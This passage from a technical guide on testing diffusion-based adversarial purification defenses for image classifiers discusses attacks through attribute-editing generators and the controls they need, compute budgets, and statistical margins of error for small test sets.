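For an attribute edit, a generative model G produces the attacked image from the photograph and a set of edit parameters θ, such as the blending weights in the face edits of Qiu and colleagues. The attacker has to differentiate through G, the purifier and the classifier. If the attacker treats G as a fixed first step, the attack optimises pixels instead of θ, and the result may no longer be an edit that G can make.

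The editor adds little computation, because all 20 purification runs in an update can share one edited image. Even a 50-step diffusion editor adds only 10,000 network evaluations over 200 updates, though it may need the same memory-saving methods as the purifier. The attacker controls the editor's random draws, and so can fix them instead of averaging over them.

Generators rarely reproduce a photograph perfectly, so this test also needs a measurement in which the photograph passes through G without the edit and then through the purifier. Otherwise, testers would blame the attribute for errors caused by G's reconstruction. The random control would apply the same attribute with random blending weights that are as smooth as the attacker's and produce an equally large change.

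The question to ask human checkers depends on the classifier's task. For face verification, they should say whether the two pictures show the same person. For a smile detector, a new hair colour doesn't change the correct answer, but an edited mouth might.

Blending weights at every location give the attacker far more freedom than a colour map does. Testers should therefore also try a version of the attack in which a single number controls the strength of the edit, and test about 20 values of it. If only the version with many weights succeeds, the purifier may be vulnerable to fine traces left by the blending rather than to the attribute change.

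### The computing budget

A 200-update attack with 20 random runs per update and 100 denoising steps per run requires 400,000 network evaluations per image, or about 205 million for 512 images. Each evaluation includes a forward and a backward pass.

| Task | Evaluations per image | For 512 images |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attack, all 100 steps | 400,000 | 204.8 million |
| Adaptive attack, 20-step surrogate | 80,000 | 41.0 million |
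| Search over 360 uniform shifts, with repeats (forward only) | 56,000 | 28.7 million |
| Scoring one set of images with 20 fresh runs (forward only) | 2,000 | 1.0 million |

Using the surrogate process, a shortened copy of the purifier, cuts the number of evaluations fivefold. If the surrogate fits in memory, the attack runs closer to seven times faster, because the full attack computes each forward pass twice. Testers could measure how much the shortcut weakens the attack by running the full attack on a few dozen images and comparing the results. Each additional colour limit r multiplies the required computation again.

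Räber and colleagues are among the few to report how long an attack took. They attacked a diffusion purifier with only nine denoising steps on 64 ImageNet images, using 100 updates. This took two A100 processors two days, or 16 images per processor per day. They don't state the number of random runs per update. If it was 20, as in the attack by Lee and Kim that they followed, each image took 18,000 evaluations. At the same number of evaluations per day, one A100 would take about 700 days to run the full attack on 512 ImageNet images, or about 140 days with the 20-step surrogate.

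Testing on CIFAR-10 should take much less compute than testing on 256×256 images, because CIFAR-10 images have a sixty-fourth as many pixels. Attacking a purifier with five DDIM steps would take even less. That attack needs 20,000 evaluations per image and no surrogate, so this purifier is the sensible first target.

### How many images are enough?

If a system classifies a share p of n attacked images correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

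±1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way for 512 images and 12 points for 64. Halving the margin takes four times as many images and four times the computation.

Several recent results come from small sets of test images. In the low-frequency test by Wesego and Rooshenas, TARO-2-AA scored less than 5 points higher than AAOpt, averaged over three trials of 64 images. Even if every trial used new images, each score would have an error of 4 to 5 points, so the test doesn't establish which defense is better.

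The scoring rule can affect measured accuracy as much as the sample does. Räber and colleagues began with 64 images that the purified system classified correctly and measured accuracy after every update. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of the attack, but the lowest reading was 21.9%, and only 14.1% of the images were classified correctly after every update. The lowest reading partly reflects random noise that happened to favour the attack, so testers should choose the final colour map on one set of random draws and score it on another.

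Using the same photographs in all six measurements makes the gaps between scores more precise than the scores themselves. If 10% of 512 photographs are classified correctly under the transferred attack but wrongly under the adaptive one, and 4% the reverse, accuracy falls by 6 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. With separate photographs for each attack and accuracies near 50%, the margin would be about 6 points, and the same fall could be due to chance.
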